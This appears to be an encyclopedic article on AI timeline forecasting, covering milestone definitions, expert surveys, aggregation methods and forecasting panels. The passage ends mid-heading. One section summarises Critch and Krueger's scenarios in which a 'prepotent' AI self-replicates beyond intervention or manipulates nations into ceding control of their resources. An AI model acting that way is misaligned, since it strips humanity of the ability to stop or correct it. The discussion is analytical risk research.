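# AI timelines: when advanced AI might arrive, and how researchers forecast it

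## What an AI timeline is, and what the forecasts are forecasts of

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or have a stated effect on the world. These estimates concern advanced AI, such as machines that can do every job a person can do, or AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments, companies and safety researchers use them to decide what to prepare for and how quickly. There is no established forecasting method, so forecasters combine several. They survey AI researchers, run forecasting panels, look at how often comparable breakthroughs have happened, extrapolate trends in computing power and test scores, measure how much AI already speeds up AI research, and watch markets and economic data.

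In conversation, people usually state a timeline as a single year, as in "AGI by 2030". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI at or above human level across most cognitive work. A careful forecast is a probability distribution over dates, so two people with the same distribution may quote different years from it. Forecasts that give the same year may also be about different events.

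### Reading a forecast

A graph of an AI timeline shows, for each calendar year, the forecaster's probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. The line can rise or stay level but never fall. It crosses 10% in the "10% year", 50% in the median year and 90% in the "90% year".

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives a milestone the probability 1 − (1 + t/10) × e^(−t/10) of arriving within t years. This curve belongs to the gamma family, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted to each respondent's answers in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The probability reaches 10% after 5.3 years, 50% after 16.8 years and 90% after 38.9 years, so this one forecast has a 10% year of 2032, a median of 2043 and a 90% year of 2065. It also gives a 26% chance of arrival within ten years and a 59% chance within twenty.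 The curve rises most steeply at the start of 2037, which is therefore the most likely moment of arrival. That is well before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

Published medians often depend on a condition that people leave out when quoting them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports on a standing panel of experts. The institute asked them how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put only a 40% probability on AGI by 2050, and their overall median would be later. Grace and colleagues likewise told respondents to assume, for one of their main questions, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative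 disruption", so the answers don't account for the possibility of a world war.

Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' curves, so a wide group curve can reflect each respondent's own uncertainty, disagreement between respondents, or both. For example, if one person is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2090, the average stays at 50% for the sixty years in between, though neither person's forecast is 50% in any of those years.

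### The milestones and their wording

Two of the main targets, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), come from Grace's surveys. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, set out a third, transformative AI (TAI), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted a term that described AI's effect on the world without taking a position on whether it resembled a human mind. "Prepotent AI" comes from two AI researchers, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. AGI has no single standard definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND.

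| Milestone | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Grace and colleagues |
| FAOL | "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for each one unaided machines do it better and more cheaply than people | Grace and colleagues |
| TAI | AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either the agricultural or the industrial revolution | Karnofsky |
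| AGI, RAND's version | systems able to do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, over a wide range of domains | Sarma and colleagues |
| AGI, the expert panel's version | a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | Forecasting Research Institute |
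| Prepotent AI | AI whose deployment would transform the Earth in a way "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity" | Critch and Krueger |

Small differences in these definitions change the forecast dates a great deal. "Every task" includes wiring a house, while the expert panel's definition of AGI requires no physical work. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI to mean machines that match a typical person in most professions, which is a much lower bar than beating people at everything. The 2023 respondents collectively put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 and on FAOL by 2116, even though the two look like nearly the same event in Grace's wording, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

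TAI is looser by design. In his longer definition, Karnofsky counts a system as transformative if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of the required size.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016.
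- It is itself the driver, as an extreme form of surveillance or autonomous weaponry might be.

An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could therefore qualify while failing at much of what people do. Such a loose definition is easy to misunderstand, and Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter it do. Ordinary business usage probably added to the confusion. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that consultants were already discussing how AI transforms companies, an effect far short of an industrial revolution.

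### Capability, deployment and change in society

The wording of a forecast also determines which stage of a long process it dates. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability arrives when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment follows when widely used products or workflows include that ability. Societal transformation begins when the effects are measurable in productivity, labor markets or national security. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

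Researchers also have to forecast how long the gaps last. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed adoption by two to four decades. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might speed up its own deployment. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it is less than one year, 50% that it is less than four and 75% that it is less than ten. His median for the spread of human-level AI through the economy is longer, so he mostly expects superhuman AI to exist before human-level AI has finished spreading.

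Combining such estimates requires care. Alexander also gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do those jobs by 2027. While negotiating a bet in the Astral Codex Ten comments, a reader multiplied that by Alexander's odds of fast diffusion and got a one-in-sixteen chance that AI replaces half of knowledge-work positions by 2030. This calculation treats AI's arrival date and the speed of its diffusion as independent. It also omits other ways to reach the same result, such as AI arriving in 2028 and spreading very quickly, so Alexander's views probably imply a somewhat higher figure.

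HLMI and FAOL both belong to the capability stage, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for each. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was drafted by language models and checked by people, say FAOL also requires economic deployment. That contradicts the question as written, though Grace's team suspects that some respondents may have read it the same way. The expert panel's definition of AGI comes close to requiring deployment, because the system must be commercially available and one that a company runs only privately would not count. The short definition of TAI requires a change in society, but the part of Karnofsky's longer definition about jobs and wages requires only the capability. Comparing two TAI forecasts therefore requires knowing which definition each forecaster used.

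### Critch and Krueger on an unknown timeline

In their 2020 report, Critch and Krueger reason about timing without forecasting it. They examine how AI could lead to human extinction and which of 29 research directions might make that less likely. The report contains no model of AI progress. The closest it comes is an estimate of the chance of natural extinction, and it has no similar calculation for AI. The estimate uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not occurred in n trials a 1 in n + 2 chance of occurring in the next. Natural causes have not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so the rule gives about a 1% chance that they will in the coming one.

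They write instead that the "AI development timeline is unknown". AI research has gone through booms and "winters" of low funding. Some had expected a winter in the 2010s, which did not come, and others thought one was still on its way. They quote a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, in which the aggregate forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents from Asia expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. They conclude from this spread of opinion, and from the majority view that HLMI will come within a century, that "it seems prudent to direct some immediate research attention" to the risks. At one point they call the majority view a "consensus", which is too strong given how much the respondents disagreed, though their argument doesn't depend on the word.

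Critch and Krueger have a separate reason not to rely on the survey's dates. On his page for their report, Critch calls prepotence a property "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence". If so, prepotent AI could arrive before the milestones that surveys ask about. The report describes several abilities that might be enough to make a system prepotent. One is the ability to copy itself and consume physical resources too fast for anyone to intervene. A virus can destroy a far more intelligent organism because it only has to get past the immune system. Another is enough social skill to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources.

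But calling prepotence a "weaker" condition is only partly right. Another route to it on Critch and Krueger's list, technological autonomy, means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers, which is at least as demanding as anything in the surveys. AGI also doesn't guarantee prepotence. A system that could do every desk job while its owners kept the power to shut it down would be AGI on most definitions, but it would not be prepotent. So prepotence could come before or after HLMI, and a survey median of 2047 for HLMI is not an earliest date for prepotence.

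Prepotent AI is by definition transformative AI that people cannot stop, so the probability of prepotent AI by any date can't exceed the probability of transformative AI by that date. In the report's ordering of events, prepotent AI arrives no earlier than transformative AI, and AI that makes human survival impossible arrives no earlier than prepotent AI. This shows that narrow systems could in principle become unstoppable early, which is all Critch and Krueger claim, but it isn't evidence that they will.

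A date for prepotence would also be hard to observe, because an AI system can become prepotent after its release. In one of the paper's scenarios, Group A's online system lacks a key ability until it picks up an algorithm that Group B has published. No launch marks the date of the change, and the developers might not notice it.

### How much of the argument depends on a date

Critch and Krueger call only for "some" attention, and that conclusion holds even if the forecast changes a lot. In the invented curve above, the median is about 17 years away. If the necessary safety research takes 15 years and starts now, there is a 44% chance that the milestone comes first. If the research starts in ten years, the chance is 71%. If the curve is stretched so that the median is 34 years away, the same delay still raises the chance from 17% to 36%. The median has to be about 168 years away before the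 delay adds less than two percentage points.

The argument therefore depends on a real chance of early arrival and on the research taking a long time, and hardly at all on the median forecast. To reject it, someone has to be confident that advanced AI is very far off or believe that work done today would be useless when it arrives. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher whom Karnofsky quotes, held something like both views. He said that AI that turns evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant. Karnofsky replied that he had found no systematic argument for timelines that long.

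Dates matter more when deciding how much to do. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of TAI within 20 years. He wrote that AI risk would probably have been a focus area for his organization even without this estimate, but that the estimate was important to ranking it as highly as he did. *AI risk timelines 10 chance by year X should be the headline* (2026) argues for publicizing the 10% year, which it puts at 2026 or perhaps 2027, because people would treat even a 10% chance of an approaching alien spacecraft as an emergency. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, but he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. By transformative AI he means AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling scientific progress. He wants governments to hedge against early arrival while also building institutions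 and treaties that may take many years. His approach seems sounder given such a wide distribution, because a plan built only around the 10% year would neglect slow work that would help in most of the remaining 90% of cases.

### The authors' later estimates

Both authors have since given dates. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029. He offered no numerical test for AGI and no model, but pointed to the number of different ways AGI could be developed from where things stood. Because 2025 passed without a system that would meet most definitions of AGI, his remaining probability needs rescaling. He had put 60 of the remaining 80 percentage points in 2026 to 2029, which implies a 75% chance that AGI arrives in those years. This figure doesn't account for anything else people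 have learned since his forecast, which is a good deal.

Krueger gives similar dates, though not always for the same thing. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that superintelligent AI, which he described as able to do anything humans can do, including robotics, was about five years away "if we don't do anything". In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, in interviews with Henri Mattila from April and June 2026, he expected superhuman AI "probably within four years" and superhuman robotics perhaps another four years after that, or less. By those estimates, the superintelligence he described to the committee could be as much as eight years away. He gave neither audience a model. His recommendations go much further than those of the 2020 report, which called for some research attention. He asked the committee for immediate international action to slow or pause AI development.

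## Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, of the Californian research group AI Impacts, has led four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, to find out what AI researchers expect. She has kept the questions almost identical so that the rounds are comparable.

In an earlier poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom found that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Grace's team adapted their definition of HLMI to make it stricter, so her respondents should give later dates, other things being equal. They did in 2016, but by 2023 their date had moved into Müller and Bostrom's 2040 to 2050 range.

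### The four rounds

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 answered in May and June 2016. The averaged forecast gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122, compared with 9 and 45 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 2022 round surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences. In 2023 Grace's team added four more publication venues, wrote to about 20,000 people and paid respondents $50 each.

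| Round | People contacted | Answered | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | Authors from the same two conferences | 738 (about 17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Small differences in data processing move these figures by a few years. Other write-ups give 2057 or 2058 as the HLMI median for 2016.

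AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024, with more than 1,000 respondents, and published it in September 2026 as ESPAI2024. Even the newest answers therefore predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026. Because of the delay, people also kept using older results. In early 2026, for example, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a newer survey that made the news in November 2026, in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The result concerns the pace researchers want, and someone could hold that view whether their median forecast for advanced AI was 2030 or 2060.

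The HLMI median hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in a single year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched. The wider pool of conferences doesn't seem to explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinion. But the same respondents barely changed their forecasts for narrower tasks. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year. Part of the difference arises because most of the tasks were already expected fairly soon, so their dates couldn't move forward as much. Still, if all the forecasts had shrunk in proportion to HLMI, a task ten years away would have moved nearly three years earlier. The drop looks more like a change of mind about AI in general than a sum of changes about particular abilities, though it may still have been reasonable.

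Between the first and third rounds, seven years apart, the median date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the date for a 10% chance moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, close to the 2016 result. Some of the 2016 respondents also took part, and their combined estimate had moved from 2062 to 2076. Panels that question the same people repeatedly can detect such shifts even when the headline figure looks stable, but Grace's surveys are not set up to do so.

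### From three answers to one curve

Each survey respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, the question lists 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent fills in how many years it will take for the probability to reach each level. In the fixed-years format, the question lists numbers of years from now (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI in 2023), and the respondent fills in the probabilities. Half the respondents get each format and keep it for the whole survey.

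Grace's team then fits a gamma curve to each person's three points. Gamma curves have two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The fitting program looks for the pair that makes this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the matching numbers of years, and F(t) is the height of the curve at t years. The invented forecast in the previous section is the gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 10. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, k and θ, it usually can't pass exactly through all three of the respondent's points.

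The last step is to average the heights of all the curves, year by year. The group's "50% year" is the year in which this average reaches 50%, and it can differ greatly from the typical respondent's own 50% year.

### Two respondents who disagree

Take two invented respondents in the fixed-probabilities format. One answers 3, 10 and 23 years. The other thinks everything will take about ten times as long and answers 32, 100 and 232 years. A gamma curve with k = 2 fits each of them almost perfectly. Here are two ways of turning them into a group forecast, in years from now:

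| Method | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities in each year | 5 | 26 | 178 |
| Average the years at each probability | 17 | 55 | 127 |

Grace's team averages probabilities. This gives a median of 26 years because, at that point, the first respondent is 93% sure that HLMI has arrived and the second is 7% sure, for an average of 50%. Averaging the years instead more than doubles the median, even though the forecasts are the same.

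The second method fails on real answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that a few enormous answers outweigh all the others. Among respondents asked in how many years FAOL would be 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

Adamczewski takes the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year. For two respondents, the median is the same as the average. If a third agrees with one of them, the median curve matches the forecast those two share, while the averaged curve lies between the two forecasts. If the third agrees with the early respondent, the median curve reaches 50% after 10 years and the averaged curve after 16. If the third agrees with the late respondent, the median curve reaches 50% after 100 years and the averaged curve after 57.

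Averaging also gives a minority a lot of influence over the early dates. With one early respondent and two late ones, the averaged curve reaches 10% after 6 years, even though two of the three respondents put the 10% date 32 years away. Similarly, in the real data, the averaged curve starts ahead of the median curve and eventually falls behind it for each of the six milestones that Adamczewski compared. So the survey's 10% date for HLMI probably depends a good deal on the respondents with the shortest timelines. This is a problem for the proposal, described earlier, to make the 10% year the headline.

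Another candidate is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. This is useful if people who say 0.1% know something others don't. But many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and even one such answer can force the group's figure to 0% or 100%. Adamczewski got the method to work only by trimming the extreme answers, and the result then depended heavily on how much he trimmed.

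### How the wording changes the answer

Grace's team gives different versions of a question to random groups of respondents, which shows how much the wording affects the answers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL), and the median forecasts were 69 years apart.

The order of the two forecasts is stranger than the size of the gap between them. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet respondents put it later. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey* that the two dates together would require a couple of human generations in which machines do AI research better and more cheaply than people, but some jobs are still not automated.

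Besides the possible misreading of FAOL as requiring adoption, Grace and colleagues offer three explanations:

- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People who get the FAOL question first consider four specific occupations and name one that they expect to be among the last to go, and thinking about hard cases may push their dates back.
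- Some respondents may have thought about physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

The 2016 data suggest that physical work is not the whole explanation. Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they had been undergraduates. The Asian group expected HLMI in 30 years but full automation of the job "AI researcher" in 109 years. For the North American group, the figures were 74 and 124 years. AI research is mostly desk work, and HLMI plainly covers it. Questions about occupations don't always produce late dates either, since both groups expected machines to be able to replace surgeons within about 40 years. Respondents seem to have had particular trouble imagining the automation of their own job. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical".

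The format of the question also affects the forecasts. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. The published median of 2047 falls between the resulting dates of 2040 and 2057 and gives the two formats equal weight, because nobody knows which is more accurate. Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show the same effect without curve fitting. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group said that HLMI would be 50% likely in 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the median probability was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

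For FAOL the effect is larger. Respondents asked how many years it would take for FAOL to become 50% likely gave a median answer of 70, but those asked for its probability 50 years from now typically said 10%. One plausible reason is that respondents in the fixed-probabilities format have to say when the event will become 90% likely, which presupposes that it will, whereas those in the fixed-years format can enter zero. This is a guess about psychology that the survey doesn't test.

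The 2016 gap in HLMI forecasts between Asia and North America was slightly wider when only China and the United States were compared. Respondents from China forecast 28 years and those from the United States 76. Seniority and citation counts made no detectable difference. Asian and North American respondents gave almost the same forecast for truck driving, a little over 10 years, but differed by about 10 years on surgeons and by 64 on full automation of labor. Researchers in the same field who see the same results may agree about an application already under development but rely more on their general outlook when asked about all human work. By 2023 the regional difference in HLMI forecasts was smaller. Asian respondents expected HLMI 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined, though this isn't quite the same comparison as Asia against North America.

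### Adamczewski's combined forecast

Adamczewski thinks that publishing separate forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) invites people to choose the one they like. He looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 results, and seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the later FAOL date.

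To correct this, he treats them as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, giving each wording equal weight. He also uses the median instead of the average, and replaces the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

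The new curves matter least. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the original gamma curves fit extremely badly, but replacing them barely changed the group forecast, so critics of the survey probably don't need to worry about them. In one poor fit, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve gave 99.98%. The fitting rule allows such errors because it treats a miss of ten percentage points the same near certainty as in the middle of the range, although moving from 90% to 99.98% is a far bigger change of belief than moving from 50% to 60%.

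The 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from the other two choices. Adamczewski rates his confidence that pooling is an improvement as "moderate" and his confidence in the median as "very low". He chose the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether it is taken across probabilities or across years.

Pooling is also a problem if half the respondents understood a question differently from the other half, because the combined date is then not a forecast of either event. Adamczewski replies that the original paper already does this when it merges the two question formats, and that readers will remember only one number whatever researchers publish. The first reply is a good one, but the second explains only why a single number would be useful, not why it should be this one. The 2073 date probably shows how far the headline date can move on the same answers,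 rather than correcting 2047.

His other recommendation, that charts show how much respondents disagree, is easier to accept. The shaded band around the original curve shows only how precisely the survey measures the average. It is narrow because the sample is large, but a reader could easily mistake that for agreement among respondents. In Adamczewski's pooled figures, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. For FAOL alone, the probabilities respondents gave for the years around 2080 to 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%.

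Respondents don't seem to realise how much they disagree. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10% said "a lot". Some of the measured spread comes from the different question formats, so the researchers may disagree somewhat less than the figures suggest.

### Who answers, and what they know

Between 15% and 21% of the people contacted in each round took part. If researchers who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to answer, the published dates are too early. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with rates around 10% for surveys that invited as many people as hers. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few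 people left after learning what it was about.

Her team also compared the people who answered with those who didn't. In 2016 the two groups were similar in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. They expect HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's dates slightly earlier.

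These are reasonable replies, but much of the FAQ concerns a different result, the median 5% chance that respondents gave to human extinction or something similarly bad. Press critics had focused on that figure, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the figure is unlikely to be the result of worried researchers taking part in large numbers. This doesn't show whether people with short timelines were more likely to take part, and neither do the demographic checks, because two researchers of the same age, country and citation count can have very different timelines. A large bias seems unlikely because the invitation was vague, but a moderate one is possible.

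Respondents may also have given little thought to when HLMI will arrive, which would explain why their answers are sensitive to wording. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of such machines. The whole survey takes about 15 minutes, and the HLMI forecast is a small part of it. The median raw answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 5, 20 and 50 years, which look like quick guesses. Grace largely concedes this, writing that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" and should be treated as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments act on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials.

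Knowing how to build AI may not help researchers predict it. Grace and colleagues raised this concern in 2017, citing Philip Tetlock's long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They gave two reasons for optimism. Progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and the average of many forecasts usually beats a forecast picked at random. But regular progress is a better argument for extrapolating trends than for surveying researchers, who may not have extrapolated trends before answering. Averaging helps when individual errors cancel out, but it doesn't remove an error that most of the field shares. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts suggests that at least one of the two averages contains a large shared error.

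There is some recent evidence about the direction of any shared error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters and the general public but had still underestimated the pace of progress. This tested only short-range predictions, so researchers who underestimated progress by 2026 could still be predicting too early a date for the automation of all jobs.

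## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and AI company leaders

Grace's surveys take a researcher about 15 minutes, and nobody scores the answers afterwards. The organizers of forecasting panels and platforms try to do better. Some select people with a record of accurate forecasts, and others let anyone take part and keep score. They usually repeat their questions and collect written reasons, and they can check who was right once the outcome is known. Checking is hard for AGI, because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2060. The organizers have found workarounds, but these affect what the forecasts mean.

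### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good written arguments.

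For distant questions, the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters also predict what another group will say and earn a reward for coming close. The theory is that the best way to guess a careful group's answer is to think carefully about the question. The weakness is that a forecaster who knows something the others don't gains nothing by using it.

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the results. The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The median expert expected it in 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097. To count as advanced AI, a single publicly known system had to:

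- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to catch it out
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play

Only 23 or 24 experts answered, and just nine of them specialized in AI. The others included specialists in nuclear and biological risks.

A second question was about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

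| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives a median of about 2077 for the superforecasters and about 2056 for the experts. Each median is later than that group's date for advanced AI. Bostrom could reasonably decline to call a system AGI even if it passed all four tests.

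Four months of discussion brought the superforecasters closer together. The spread of their dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%, though nine people are too few to make much of that. Teams that expected AI sooner cited recent progress and the chance that larger models would keep improving. Those who expected it later thought that new breakthroughs would be necessary. Some teams also cited other people's forecasts, including Karnofsky's and a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, so the tournament isn't fully independent of the other evidence on timelines. (When Hadshar put some of the superforecasters' own estimates into Cotra's model, its median came out at about 2080.)

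The institute questioned participants again after the tournament, without rewards for accuracy, and got much lower probabilities. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound change. The straight line through their Bostrom answers gives about 42% for the same year. The definitions differ, but some answers conflict even under the same definition. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. Any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100, so at least some of these people contradicted themselves. Similarly, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

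So question wording seems to affect even people with good forecasting records, as it does respondents to Grace's surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer 2060 to 2046.

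### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched a standing panel, LEAP, in June 2025 and described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI industry workers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They answer a new set of questions roughly every month.

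The AGI forecast quoted earlier comes from Wave 8 of the panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It uses the panel's own definition of AGI, which requires performance at the level of a 90th-percentile professional in non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the spread around that year as a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047. In the 2022 tournament, their forecast for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', so that gap seems to have closed, although the two forecasts define the target differently.

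To get an overall forecast from the experts' figures, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| Year | If most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall forecast reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional forecast's 50% point in 2050 and its 75% point in 2065, so linear interpolation puts the overall median at about 2057.

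This calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast, but the expert who said 80% may not be the one who said 2050. A panelist who is 95% sure that AGI will come, and expects it in 2035 if it does, has an overall median only slightly after 2035. A panelist who puts the chance at 45% has no median this century. The institute could calculate each panelist's overall median and report the middle one, which might not be 2057.

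A standing panel lets researchers track how forecasters' views change. In Wave 8, the institute repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier, about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Answers used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed by one level or less, while about 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

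The institute has also published results from Waves 9 and 10, but they include no newer AGI date. In Wave 10, panelists considered a "rapid" scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by only 5% a year in 2050, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Someone who holds that view could expect AGI soon and transformative AI much later, or never.

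### Forecasting a future vote

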